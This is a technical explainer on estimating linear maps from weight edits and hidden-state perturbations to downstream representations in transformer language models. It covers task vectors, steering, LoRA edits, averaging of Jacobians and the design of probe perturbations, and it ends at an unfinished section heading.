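# Estimating linear maps from weight perturbations to downstream representations in language models

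## What is perturbed, what is measured and why a linear map is wanted

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). It computes these scores through a stack of layers, and a change at one layer changes the outputs of later layers. A linear map from the early change to the late one is a matrix. Multiplying the early change by this matrix gives an estimate of the late change. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside such networks, want this matrix because it is much easier to work with than the network. For instance, they can use it to calculate which early change would produce a particular late change. But few papers study such maps directly, and networks are not linear, so the estimate needs a lot of checking.

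### Hidden states and what comes after them

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector of d numbers for each token of the text, and the value of that vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. The dimension d is in the hundreds in small models and can reach the tens of thousands in large ones (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, 2021).

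Each layer computes something from the hidden state and adds the result to it. The state after layer 10 is therefore the token's original encoding plus the additions from ten layers, and this running sum is called the residual stream. The additions come from attention heads, which bring in information from the hidden states of other tokens, and from a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network inside the layer that processes each token separately. The model multiplies the final hidden state by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score, or logit, per token. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt "I like this movie. Sentiment:". The answer depends on whether the last token's final hidden state gives "positive" a higher logit than "negative".

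Call the hidden state of one token after layer l simply h, and the hidden state after some later layer z. Everything that happens in between is a function:

z = F(h)

F differs from prompt to prompt, because the attention heads also draw on the other tokens. Now someone changes h by a small vector Δh. The later state moves by

Δz = F(h + Δh) − F(h)

Δh is the perturbation and Δz is the measurement. The goal is to estimate the transport map, a d × d matrix A for which Δz ≈ A Δh. Since a change at one token also affects the tokens after it, the experimenter has to choose which token's downstream state to record. Yang and colleagues perturb and record at the last token of the prompt.

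### Two things called "task vector"

The perturbation can start in the weights or in the hidden state itself, and unluckily the literature uses the name "task vector" for both.

The older sense comes from Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. They fine-tune a model (train it a little further on examples of a task) and subtract the old weights from the new ones. The difference is a weight task vector, with one entry per weight. Adding it to the original weights gives the fine-tuned model, and subtracting it moves the weights in the opposite direction. In one experiment, fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments raised the share of its generated texts that were toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the weight task vector from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of prediction error, lower being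 better) rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size had no effect on toxicity.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used the name "task vector", with a footnote to Ilharco and colleagues, for a hidden state, and left the weights unchanged. Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model infers from the two examples that the task is to name a colour and continues with "Yellow". Hendel and colleagues ran such prompts with a dummy query, "Plum", in the last place and saved the hidden state of the final arrow at a middle layer, a vector with only d entries. Then they ran the model on a new query with no examples and replaced the arrow's hidden state with the saved one. Over 18 simple tasks, this kept around 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reach with examples in the prompt. With neither the examples nor the saved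 state, accuracy was 10–20%.

Overwriting a hidden state is the same as adding the difference between the new state and the old one. Yang and colleagues restate the method in this additive form, where the hidden-state task vector is a Δh. They also train such vectors directly by gradient descent instead of extracting them from a prompt. Their procedure for estimating a linear map is the most explicit one in print. It perturbs only hidden states, although the term "task vector" may suggest a change to the weights.

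An edit to the weights of layer l changes the hidden states that layer outputs. If the later layers are unedited, they respond exactly as they would if the same changes had been added directly to those hidden states. A linear account of a weight edit therefore needs one map from weights to hidden state (its first-order version is the pushforward) and another from hidden state to later hidden state. One practical difference is that Yang and colleagues usually add their vector at a single token, whereas a weight edit changes the hidden states of all tokens, each by a different amount.

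### The first-order approximation

Suppose the residual stream held a single number, and the layers between h and z added a tenth of its square (an invented toy, for the arithmetic only):

z = h + 0.1 h²

The function z = h + 0.1h² equals 2.4 at h = 2. Its slope there is 1 + 0.2h = 1.4, so to first order a change of Δh moves z by 1.4 Δh. For Δh = 0.1, the estimate is 0.14 and the true change is 0.141. For Δh = 1, the estimate is 1.4 and the true change is 1.5. Making the perturbation ten times larger makes the error a hundred times larger, because the error of a first-order approximation usually grows with the square of the step.

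When each state has d numbers instead of one, the slope becomes a d × d table, which has a million entries for d = 1,000. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which coordinate i of the later state changes when coordinate j of the earlier state changes. This table is the Jacobian, J, and the approximation is Δz ≈ J Δh.

In the toy, the slope at h = −5 is 0, so a small change there does almost nothing. A Jacobian likewise varies from prompt to prompt, but a transport map is a single matrix that has to serve for many prompts. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gets such a matrix by averaging Jacobians over a thousand prompts. It argues that one prompt's Jacobian mixes the model's general disposition to produce a word with that prompt's particular use of the concept, and that averaging isolates the general part. That may well be right, but an average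 can also be wrong for every case that went into it. In the toy, the slopes at 2 and −5 average to 0.7, which is wrong at both points.

The estimate can go wrong because the step is too large or because the prompt is unlike the others. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) bounds these two errors separately, the first in terms of the curvature of the response and the second in terms of how much the slopes vary with the input.

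### Why a matrix might be enough, and why it might not

The first reason to use a matrix is that layers only add to the residual stream, so Δh travels forward unchanged and the later layers' responses to it are added on top. In the toy example, the unchanged Δh contributed the 1 in the slope of 1.4. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as having a "deeply linear structure" because each layer takes its input from it through one linear projection and adds its output through another. Much of attention is also linear. Once the attention weights (the shares in which a head draws on the various tokens) are fixed, a head only multiplies hidden states by matrices and sums the results, so an added vector passes through it by matrix multiplication.

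The other argument for a linear map is that any smooth function, including a transformer built from smooth parts, is close to linear for small enough changes. On its own, this is weak support, because it holds for every smooth network, trained or not, and does not establish whether any change people care about is small enough. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, linearised vision-language models with respect to their weights and fine-tuned them in that form, and weight task vectors then combined considerably better. They had to impose linearity to get this gain, which hints that ordinary fine-tuning does not stay within the linear range.

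Elhage and colleagues also based their linear account mainly on toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and they did not treat normalisation explicitly. Full-sized models have many more layers, as well as MLPs and normalisation, and these are likely to cause problems for a linear account.

Each layer normalises the hidden state to a standard size before computing anything else, so multiplying the whole state by 1.5 does not change the output the layer computes. For the same reason, adding a fixed Δh changes that output less when the hidden state has a larger norm.

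Attention weights are another difficulty. A head computes them by multiplying two projections of the hidden states with each other and applying a softmax, which exponentiates the resulting scores and scales them to add up to one. A perturbation can therefore change which tokens the head draws on, and an analysis that holds the attention weights fixed leaves out this effect.

The MLPs in Llama, Gemma, Qwen and most other recent models are gated, meaning that they multiply a value by a gate, both computed from the same hidden state. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) derives the first-order effect of a small Δh on such a block. The result has one term for the change in the gate and one for the change in the value. Both terms depend on the unperturbed state, so the matrix varies with the prompt. The first-order formula also drops the product of the two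 changes, which matters more as the changes grow. If gate and value both rise by 1%, their product rises by 2.01% and the linear estimate is 2%. If both rise by 50%, the product rises by 125% and the estimate is 100%.

Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the effect of an added vector propagates largely linearly despite the model's nonlinear parts. Only measurement can establish the layers, vector sizes and prompts for which this holds.

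### What the map is for

The simplest use of A is prediction. Given A, one multiplication estimates the effect of an edit, and a second multiplication by the unembedding matrix converts this into estimated changes in the logits (ignoring the normalisation that usually comes just before). For a single edit this saves little computation, because one run of the edited model gives the exact answer. It saves more when there are thousands of candidate edits, or when the aim is to find an edit that produces a desired change in the logits. For example, the row for "positive" in the product of the unembedding matrix and A is the direction at the early layer that, on the linear estimate, raises the logit of "positive" fastest.

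The map can also help trace how an edit reaches the output. Yang and colleagues multiplied their trained vectors directly by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens they favoured. Vectors for late layers favoured words related to the task, while those for early layers favoured apparently random tokens, even though they also improved the model's answers. Later layers must therefore convert the early vectors into a form that the unembedding matrix can use, and a linear map across those layers is a way to examine that conversion.

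The third use is to connect fine-tuning with steering, which adds a vector to hidden states while the model runs in order to change its behaviour. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026) observe in *Recoverable but Not Stationary* that people mostly treat the two as separate tools. Steering is trivial to express as a weight change, because a layer that computes Wh + b has a constant bias b, and *Why Steering Works* (2026) points out that adding a steering vector amounts to changing b. Going from a weight edit to a steering vector is harder, since a general edit adds a different vector for each input.

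Sometimes, though, the vectors are nearly parallel. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined models fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small low-rank addition to them. It compared the vectors that this addition contributed at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between pairs almost always had an absolute value close to one, so fine-tuning had in effect learned a single direction. However, the vectors could still differ in sign and length, which are both fixed for an ordinary steering vector.

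Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko found a looser match. They took one gradient step on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, computed the resulting shift in its hidden states, and compared it with a steering vector built independently, using true and false statements. The two vectors were clearly related but clearly different, with a cosine of about 0.58 at late layers. About a third of the shift's squared length therefore lay along the steering vector.

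Adila and colleagues compared steering with full fine-tuning by accuracy. They trained steering functions, whose added vector may depend on the input, and placed them after each full layer. Training 0.04% of the parameters brought average accuracy within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning. Equal accuracy does not imply equal hidden states, and they also show how the methods differ. If the MLP's internal features are held fixed, changing its output weights alters the MLP's contribution but not the incoming residual stream. Steering after the layer acts on the sum of the two and in general cannot treat them separately. Kunda and colleagues come closest to a practical conversion. They use the first-order approximation, averaged over prompts, to turn LoRA additions into steering vectors, and hope to combine several behaviours by adding the vectors.

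For any of these uses, the experimenter first chooses the layers, the token and the kind of change, then makes probe perturbations (deliberate changes at the early layer), records the responses and fits the matrix to these records. The experimenter then checks the range of perturbation sizes over which the response stays close to proportional and tests the matrix on perturbations that were not used in the fit. Interpreting the matrix, for example as a rotation and a stretch, should come last, because any matrix can be interpreted that way, including one fitted to noise.

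## Turning a weight change into a linear problem

A transport map takes a vector of d numbers as input, but an edit to a d × d weight matrix has d² numbers. The experimenter must first compute the vector that the edit adds to the hidden state, which varies from prompt to prompt.

### The shift that an edit causes

Take one weight matrix W in the model. It receives an input vector x and outputs Wx. Now replace W by W + D and leave all other weights alone. Nothing before W has changed, so x is the same as before and the new output is

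(W + D)x = Wx + Dx

The shift Dx is exact, however large D is. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) use this identity in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* to study why models fail at an old task after fine-tuning on a new one. They also assume that the columns of D are orthogonal to those of W, which makes the shift orthogonal to every earlier output. The identity holds without that assumption.

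Suppose W writes straight into the residual stream, as the last matrix of an MLP does. The hidden state h then becomes h + Dx, and to first order the later state z moves by

Δz ≈ J(x) D x

Here J(x) is the Jacobian from W's output to z. The notation is shorthand, since the Jacobian depends on the whole prompt. On a fixed prompt the estimate is linear in D, so doubling the edit doubles the estimate, and the estimate for two edits combined is the sum of their separate estimates.

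In an invented example with d = 2, let D have a single non-zero entry, 0.1, in its first row and second column. A prompt with x = (3, 2) gives Dx = (0.2, 0). If the first column of J is (1.2, −0.5), the later state moves by about (0.24, −0.10). On a prompt with x = (3, 0), Dx is zero, so the same edit has no effect.

For a matrix deeper inside the layer, the formula stays the same but J has to cover the rest of the layer too. Adila and colleagues work this out for the gated MLP, which computes

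W_d( φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h )

where W_g produces the gate, W_u the value and W_d the output, φ is a nonlinear function and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Call the vector inside the brackets m. Changing W_d by D_d shifts the output by D_d m. Changes D_g and D_u to the other two matrices contribute first-order terms of the same form as those for a vector Δh added in front of the MLP, with D_g h in the place of W_g Δh and D_u h in the place of W_u Δh. Adila and colleagues conclude that the two expansions differ only by D_d m.

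That conclusion applies only to the form of the terms. In general, no single Δh can reproduce a given edit, because it would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = D_g h and W_u Δh = D_u h. An MLP's inner dimension is usually larger than d, so each of these is a system of more than d equations in d unknowns. A vector added after the MLP can match any change in the MLP's output, because that change is itself a vector of d numbers.

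Adila and colleagues steer after the whole layer, which can also approximate changes to attention. On a small Llama model, they found that the MLP's output had only 40–70% of the magnitude of the full layer output.

### Biases, and edits in many layers

Changing a bias by c adds the vector c at every token of every prompt. A hidden-state task vector is also the same for every prompt, but it isn't added at every token. The estimate becomes J(x)c, where only J(x), the response of the later layers, still depends on the prompt.

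A general edit contains a bias change as well. If x̄ is the average input over many prompts, then

Dx = Dx̄ + D(x − x̄)

A fixed vector can reproduce the term Dx̄, which is the same for all prompts, but not D(x − x̄), which varies with the prompt. For a rank-one edit, D = uvᵀ, the shift is (v·x)u, so it always lies along u, but its length and sign depend on the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* found this pattern in LoRA fine-tunes.

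Ordinary fine-tuning changes matrices in every layer. To first order, the effects of these changes add, and each edited matrix contributes its own term J(x)Dx, with its own input and Jacobian. The sum omits terms that involve products of edits. These terms arise because, for example, an edit in layer 3 changes the input to layer 4, and an edit in layer 4 then acts on that changed input.

These products can be large in a deep model even if every edit is small. Zheng and colleagues analyse a simplified network in which each layer multiplies its input by I + W, with no attention or nonlinearity. They bound the final shift by Lε(1 + δ)^(L−1) times the size of the input, where L is the number of layers, δ limits the size of each W and ε limits the size of each edit. Suppose there are 32 layers, every W is zero, and the edit adds 0.01 times the identity to each. The first-order sum is 0.32 times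 the input, but the true shift is 1.01³² − 1, or about 0.375 times the input. With δ close to zero, the bound is also about 0.32, so it is also reliable only to first order.

### Counting the unknowns

Coordinate i of the estimate is the sum of J_ij D_jk x_k over all j and k, so every entry of D has a coefficient for every coordinate of z. A general linear map from a d × d edit to a d-vector has d³ coefficients. For d = 4,096, that is 68.7 billion coefficients, or 137 gigabytes at two bytes each. One run of an edited model gives only 4,096 equations, so fitting the map with no further assumptions would take at least 16.8 million edited runs. The transport map has d² entries, about 16.8 million, and in principle 4,096 independent perturbations are enough to determine it.

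On a single prompt, each coefficient of the large map is one entry of J times one entry of x, so if x is known, only J is needed. This suggests the most general way to shrink the problem, which is to run the unedited model once to record x, compute Dx exactly, and estimate only the response to Dx. The fit requires no weight edits, so the procedure of Yang and colleagues can be used for weight changes too.

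Another option is to restrict D. LoRA writes D as a product BC, where B has d rows and r columns and C has r rows and d columns. With r = 8, B and C together have 65,536 entries, compared with 16.8 million for an unrestricted D. But D is not linear in B and C together, because doubling both makes D four times as large. To keep the problem linear, the experimenter can hold B and C fixed and vary an r × r matrix S between them, so that D = BSC. S has only 64 entries when r = 8.

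The most drastic restriction is to allow only combinations of a few existing weight task vectors:

D(s) = s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + … + sₙDₙ

Kunda and colleagues do this with three LoRA adapters, which they trained to make a model answer in one style each: laboured analogies, bullet points, or archaic language. They treat a layer's output as a function of the incoming residual stream and of s, and differentiate it with respect to s at s = 0. The derivative has one column per adapter, which gives the shift in the layer's output that the adapter causes per unit of s.

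| What the experimenter varies | Entries in the linear map (d = 4,096) | Edits that the map covers |
|---|---|---|
| All entries of D | 68.7 billion | Any edit to the matrix |
| The vector Dx, computed exactly | 16.8 million | Any edit to the matrix, if x is known |
| S in D = BSC, with rank 8 | 262,144 | Edits with the same B and C |
| Coefficients on three weight task vectors | 12,288 | Combinations of the three |

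The small maps take little compute because they cover few weight changes. Adding a fourth adapter to Kunda and colleagues' map requires computing a fourth column, whereas a transport map can take the new adapter's Dx as input without refitting.

A map in s also cannot represent interactions between adapters. Kunda and colleagues train corrective matrices and multiply them by products such as s₁s₂, so that a correction applies only when two adapters are active together. The derivative of s₁s₂ at s = 0 is zero, so the first-order map omits these corrections. Including them requires a more general form of the expansion.

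### Every token changes

The derivation so far has followed one token. An edited matrix acts on all of them, and each has its own input x_t. Attention then carries the shifts from earlier tokens to later ones, so the later state at the last token T moves by

Δz_T ≈ Σ_t J_Tt D x_t

where J_Tt is the Jacobian from the edited output at token t to the later state at token T.

Perturbing only the last token measures J_TT and misses the other terms, whose combined effect may not be small. In a hypothetical example where the last token's own shift contributes 1 and each of 39 earlier tokens contributes 0.02 in the same direction, the earlier tokens supply 0.78 of a total of 1.78. Adding one fixed vector at every token measures the sum of the J_Tt. This sum gives the effect of a bias change, but not of a general D, which adds a different vector at each token.

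A separate map for each token position would account for the effects that other tokens have on z through attention, but it would add many unknowns. Applying the weight edit only at the last token makes the single-token formula correct, but this answers a narrower question than how the fine-tuned model behaves. When the edit applies at every token, the formula is correct only if there is no attention between the edit and the measurement, as when the edit is to an MLP and z is the output of the same layer.

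### Edits to queries and keys

The query and key matrices affect the residual stream only by changing which tokens a head attends to. The query matrix acts on the current token's representation x, the key matrix acts on the representation of each token the head might attend to, and the attention scores are computed from the resulting queries and keys. An edit D to the query matrix shifts the query by exactly Dx, and if the keys stay fixed, the scores shift in proportion. If the keys change too, the scores also gain a second-order term from the product of the two changes. The scores then pass through a softmax, which is far from linear over its full range.

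Suppose a head splits its attention evenly between two tokens. The slope of the first token's attention weight with respect to its score is then 0.25. Raising the score by 0.1 increases the attention weight from 0.5 to 0.525, which matches the linear estimate. Raising it by 2 gives 0.88, while the estimate is 1. Raising it by 4 gives 0.98, while the estimate is 1.5, which is impossible because an attention weight cannot exceed 1.

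The linear estimate has a larger error, in the other direction, when a head starts out fixed on one token. At an attention weight of 0.99, the slope with respect to the score is only about 0.01. An edit that lowers the score by 4.6 reduces the weight to about 0.5, but the linear estimate is 0.94. First-order estimates are therefore least reliable for edits that redirect a head from one token to another, and a fine-tuned model may well depend on such edits.

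The experimenter can avoid approximating this step by running the edited layer and subtracting the original output. This gives the true Δh at every token, including the effect of the softmax, so the linear map is needed only from that point on. Adila and colleagues call the same difference, fine-tuned hidden state minus base hidden state, an "oracle" and use it as a theoretical target, because adding it to the base state reproduces the fine-tuned state exactly. Computing Δh this way requires running the edited layer for each prompt and each edit, so it suits a handful of candidate edits better than thousands.

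### Averages over prompts

A transport map has to serve many prompts, so an average Jacobian J̄ takes the place of J(x). It is tempting to average the inputs too and estimate the typical effect of an edit as J̄ D x̄. But the average of a product is not the product of the averages:

average of J(x)Dx = J̄Dx̄ + average of (J(x) − J̄) D (x − x̄)

The last term is a covariance, which is zero if the later layers' response is uncorrelated with the input to the edited matrix.

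With one number per state and two invented prompts, the arithmetic is short. Let D = 0.1.

| | J | x | JDx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Average | 1.25 | 2 | 0.325 |

The product of the averages is 1.25 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.25. The true average is 0.325, and the difference of 0.075 is the covariance term. Keeping each prompt's own x does not correct the average, because with J̄ = 1.25 the estimates are 0.375 and 0.125, which also average 0.25.

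We have reason to expect some covariance in a real model, because the same text determines both the input to the edited matrix and the behaviour of the layers after it. The covariance term also depends on D, so an experimenter cannot measure it for one edit and reuse that value for all others. In general, describing the term takes d³ numbers. On a single prompt, every coefficient was a product of one entry of J and one entry of x, but this is no longer true after averaging.

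Kunda and colleagues avoid this error because they average the whole product for each adapter. Their average is the single matrix with the smallest mean squared distance from the prompts' own matrices. They bound this mean squared distance by L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between any two inputs in the data and Q is an upper bound on how fast the matrix changes with the input. One unusual prompt can make L large, so the bound may be very loose.

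One of the penalties in their method for merging adapters is a more direct measure. It divides the size of the shift's covariance across prompts by the shift's mean squared length. A value of zero means every prompt gets the same shift.

### The pushforward identity

Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko write the first-order relation for all weights at once. If θ is the list of every weight in the model and δθ a change to it, then

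h_ℓ(x; θ + δθ) − h_ℓ(x; θ) ≈ D_θh_ℓ(x; θ) δθ

In this formula, x is the whole input text, h_ℓ is the hidden state at layer ℓ, and D_θ is the derivative with respect to the weights. The right-hand side is the pushforward of δθ. If δθ changes only one matrix before layer ℓ, the pushforward reduces to J(x)Dx, summed over tokens. For a model with 7 billion weights and d = 4,096, the derivative would be a matrix with about 29 trillion entries. The experimenter doesn't have to build this matrix, because they only need its product with one δθ at a time, which they can get by differentiation or from a pair of model runs.

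Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko average the pushforward over examples and propose the result, v_ℓ, as a candidate steering vector, which they then test in running models. Because they average the whole product, v_ℓ is the correct first-order mean shift for that δθ. They also state that v_ℓ has the same first-order effect on the loss as the weight change, but this requires extra conditions. Suppose an edit shifts one prompt's state by +1 and another's by −1, and each shift lowers the loss on its prompt. The average shift is zero, so the steering vector leaves both losses unchanged. The equivalence also fails for edits after layer ℓ, which change the loss without moving h_ℓ.

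Whether one average vector is enough depends on how much the shifts vary between examples. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko measured this in a four-layer transformer with d = 128, trained to copy, reverse and sort digits and to do modular addition. They let the model forget a task, retrained it briefly, and mapped weight changes drawn from the span of the retraining steps to the resulting shifts. Depending on the layer, the shifts occupied between 1.7 and 11.4 effective dimensions (by the participation ratio, which counts dimensions in proportion to their share of the variance). Eight directions accounted for 72% to 98% of the variance. A single vector would lose much of the variation at some layers, but a small set of directions might be enough. The model has only about half a million weights, so these results are weak evidence about large models.

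### Task matrices

A different line of work fits a matrix directly between an original model and its fine-tuned version. O'Brien, Gajulapalli and Xia (2025), in *Linear Maps for Cross-Model Finetuning Transfer*, define a task matrix M by

M h ≈ y

where h is the original model's hidden state at some intermediate layer and y is the fine-tuned model's state at the last layer, for the same input. They run the training examples through both models and record the state of a special token, [CLS], that stands for the whole input. They then fit M by least squares. On a test example they run only the original model, multiply its hidden state by M, and hand the result to the fine-tuned model's classifier.

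They compared this with training a new linear classifier on the original model's final states. The accuracies for RoBERTa-large, a text model from before the current generation of chatbots, were:

| Dataset | New linear classifier | Task matrix | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion (6 classes) | 58.9% | 66.0% | 91.4% |
| HANS (2) | 81.3% | 96.8% | 100.0% |
| BLiMP (67) | 66.3% | 75.3% | 83.0% |
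| TREC-6 (6) | 79.8% | 84.9% | 95.1% |
| SNLI (3) | 71.2% | 76.3% | 88.7% |
| ATIS (18) | 89.3% | 95.5% | 97.8% |
| Banking77 (77) | 64.3% | 83.2% | 92.0% |

The task matrix beat the new classifier on all seven datasets. O'Brien and colleagues write that the matrix often comes within a percentage point of fine-tuned accuracy on RoBERTa, but the smallest gap in these results is 2.3 points, and the gap on Emotion is 25. The conference abstract, *Task Matrices*, claims only marginal improvements on some datasets.

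Results for the image model CLIP were just as uneven. When the classifier was randomly initialised and frozen, the task matrix reached 99% on handwritten digits, compared with 99.4% for the fine-tuned model, but only 67.7% on photographed house numbers, where the fine-tuned model reached 96.3%.

The matrix contributes to accuracy. When O'Brien and colleagues left it out and passed RoBERTa's original states to the fine-tuned classifier, accuracy on Banking77 was 1.7%. More training data does not always improve the matrix, however. For CLIP, where d = 768, accuracy on one dataset rose with the number of training images but fell sharply when that number came close to 768. At that point the matrix can fit every training example exactly, including the noise.

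M h ≈ y is limited for predicting the effect of edits because it doesn't include the weight change. That change was fixed before the fit, and the data contain many inputs but only one edit. O'Brien and colleagues did fit one CLIP matrix to as many as eight datasets, each with its own fine-tuned model, and accuracy fell from 92% to 81%. One matrix can be used for several models in this case because the images differ between datasets. Given the same image and two different fine-tuned models, M receives the same h and so returns the same output for both.

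The fit also has to reproduce the whole final state, most of which may be unrelated to the edit. In an idealised linear model, the original final state is Kh, and fine-tuning adds D to a single matrix that takes h as its input. The fine-tuned final state is then Kh + JDh, so the task matrix is M = K + JD. Predicting the final state under a new edit D′ requires K + JD′, so J has to be known separately from D. Subtracting K from M gives only the product JD. If D is known and has full rank, the experimenter can solve for J. If D is a LoRA change of rank 8 and d is 4,096, the product contains the response to only eight directions and no information about the other 4,088.

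## Choosing the probe perturbations

A single vector whose effect is of interest, such as a trained hidden-state task vector, is an obvious but poor choice of probe perturbation for estimating a transport map. Adding it on a thousand prompts gives a thousand measurements of the same direction out of d, so a matrix fitted to them is useless. Yang and colleagues derive this result and choose their probes to avoid the problem.

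### When every probe is the same vector

Call the task vector τ and add it on n prompts. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the size of the fitted matrix, finds the A that minimises

Σ ‖Δz_i − Aτ‖² + k‖A‖²

where Δz_i is the change on prompt i and k is the strength of the penalty. At the minimum the derivative is zero, which gives

kA = n(q − Aτ)τᵀ

where q is the average of the n recorded changes. The right-hand side is a column multiplied by the row τᵀ, so A has rank one. Solving for A gives

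A = n / (k + n‖τ‖²) · qτᵀ

Every row of this matrix is a scaled copy of τ. More prompts make q more accurate but don't add a second direction. The predicted change is zero for any vector orthogonal to τ. This is almost certainly wrong, because the residual stream carries every added vector forward.

For example, if d = 2, τ = (2, 0), q = (1, 3) and the penalty is negligible, the rows of A are (0.5, 0) and (1.5, 0). The second column of A is zero because every probe's second coordinate is zero, but the true map's second column could be anything.

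A rank-one A also ruins the test Yang and colleagues want to run. They multiply the unembedding rows for "positive" and "negative" by the fitted matrix A, add the two results, rescale the sum to the length of τ and inject it into the model. If A has rank one, the result is τ or −τ, whatever the unembedding rows are. The reconstructed vector would then work as well as the original, but that would not be evidence about the layers in between.

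### Adding noise to the task vector

Yang and colleagues avoid this by giving each probe its own noise. They first train τ for layer l to raise the probability of the correct label on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences with the labels "positive" and "negative". They then go back to the same prompts. For each probe they draw d independent Gaussian numbers, scale this noise vector e_i to exactly half the length of τ, and inject

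τ + e_i, with ‖e_i‖ = ½‖τ‖

at the last token of layer l. The remaining layers run as usual. The measurement is the last token's final-layer state minus the state it has without the injection.

The noise makes the probes point in different directions, but they still differ much less than one might expect. The paper gives their second-moment matrix, the average of each probe multiplied by its own transpose, as

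ττᵀ + (‖τ‖² / 4d) I

These figures are calculated from the formula and are not results from the paper. The second moment is ‖τ‖²(1 + 1/(4d)) along τ and ‖τ‖²/(4d) along any direction orthogonal to it. The noise is half as long as τ but is spread over d directions, so the ratio of the two moments is 4d + 1, or 16,385 for d = 4,096. Taking the square root, a typical probe's component along τ is about 128 times as large as its component along any one orthogonal direction.

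If the measurement errors are similar for all probes, the standard error of the fitted response is about 128 times as large across τ as along τ. A ridge penalty strong enough to halve the fitted response across τ reduces the response along τ by only 0.006%, so a heavy penalty brings the fit back towards the rank-one matrix.

Lengthening the noise reduces the imbalance slowly. Noise of the same length as τ lowers the ratio to d + 1, or 4,097, and a ratio of 2 would take noise 64 times as long as τ. The imbalance does no harm if an experimenter only wants to predict the effect of τ and of vectors close to it, but it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to multiply the matrix by the shift from an unrelated weight edit.

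The scheme also measures slightly different things in different directions. The fit captures the average response over the step from h to h + τ along τ, but across τ it captures the response to small noise around h + τ, where the slopes may have changed. In the earlier toy, z = h + 0.1h², the average slope over a step from 2 to 3 is 1.5, while the slope is 1.4 at 2 and 1.6 at 3. A fitted matrix can therefore combine the two kinds of slope with nothing in its entries to indicate this.

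### Isotropic noise and plus-and-minus pairs

The simplest alternative is to leave out τ and inject only the noise. The noise has the same second moment in all directions, so the fit is equally accurate in all of them, provided the measurement error is also uniform across directions. This suits a general-purpose map for edits nobody has chosen yet.

Random probes give a weak signal in any particular direction. A random probe of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions typically extends only 1/64 along a given direction. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko prove an equivalent result for random search over weights. They show that at a fixed step length, the signal from a useful direction falls inversely with the square root of the number of dimensions searched, if the added dimensions contain nothing useful. They checked this on LoRA adapters for two small GPT-2 models that had forgotten a task. Searching a 16-dimensional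 subspace spanned by retraining steps improved the score on that task by 0.134 on average. Adding 16 mostly irrelevant dimensions reduced the gain to 0.055. An experimenter who cares about a few dozen directions should likewise concentrate most of the probes on them.

Any probe can also come with its negative. Half the difference between the two later states is

½[F(h + Δh) − F(h − Δh)]

and the second-order error cancels. In the toy at h = 2, a step of 1 up gives 3.9 and a step of 1 down gives 1.1, and half the difference is 1.4, exactly the slope. A single step up gives 1.5. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko apply such pairs to the weights and measure the loss. They also compute half the sum of the two losses minus the original loss, which isolates the curvature. The same arithmetic works for hidden states.

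A pair takes two perturbed runs to cover one direction, so a fixed budget covers half as many directions as it would with single injections. The pair estimates the slope at h, while a single injection measures the effect of adding Δh. If Δh is a full-length task vector, the experimenter may want to measure that effect instead of the slope.

### Directions that the model may treat differently

Random directions may not represent meaningful ones well. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, rotated a hidden state at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B towards a chosen direction and measured how far the state at the second-to-last layer moved. They recorded the angle at which the response crossed a threshold, for single directions and for mixtures of two, and summarised each pair by an exponent p. If p = 2, a mixture is as effective as either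 direction alone, after each is scaled by its sensitivity. A linear map gives p = 2 when its responses to the two directions are orthogonal. If p is larger, the model responds less to the mixture than to the single directions.

| Direction | How they made it | Mean p (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Drawn evenly from all directions | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) |
| Principal component | Greatest variance among real hidden states | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) |
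| Random difference | Average of 30 differences between unrelated hidden states | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) |
| MELBO | Optimised to cause the largest later change | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) |
| Sparse autoencoder | Taken from a network that splits hidden states into a few reusable vectors | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) |
| Contrastive | Average difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) |

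The excess of p over 2 has little effect for a pair of directions. At p = 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% larger to cross the threshold than at p = 2. Extrapolating the formula from the pairs in the experiment to an even mixture of 100 directions gives 35%. A random probe is presumably a mixture of very many meaningful directions, so a map fitted only to random probes could underestimate the response to a single meaningful direction.

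That is a reason to include some contrastive directions among the probes, though the measurements come from perturbations large enough to produce half the maximum response, so they are weaker evidence about small ones. The optimiser selects MELBO directions for a large response, which makes them useful for finding the directions to which the later layers are most sensitive, but a probe set made up only of them would leave out the less sensitive directions.

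Differences between randomly chosen hidden states have the same pattern of variation as the states themselves. Using these differences as probes makes the fit most accurate in the directions where the model's states normally vary. However, it also brings back some of the imbalance, since hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others.

### Why observed states cannot replace injections

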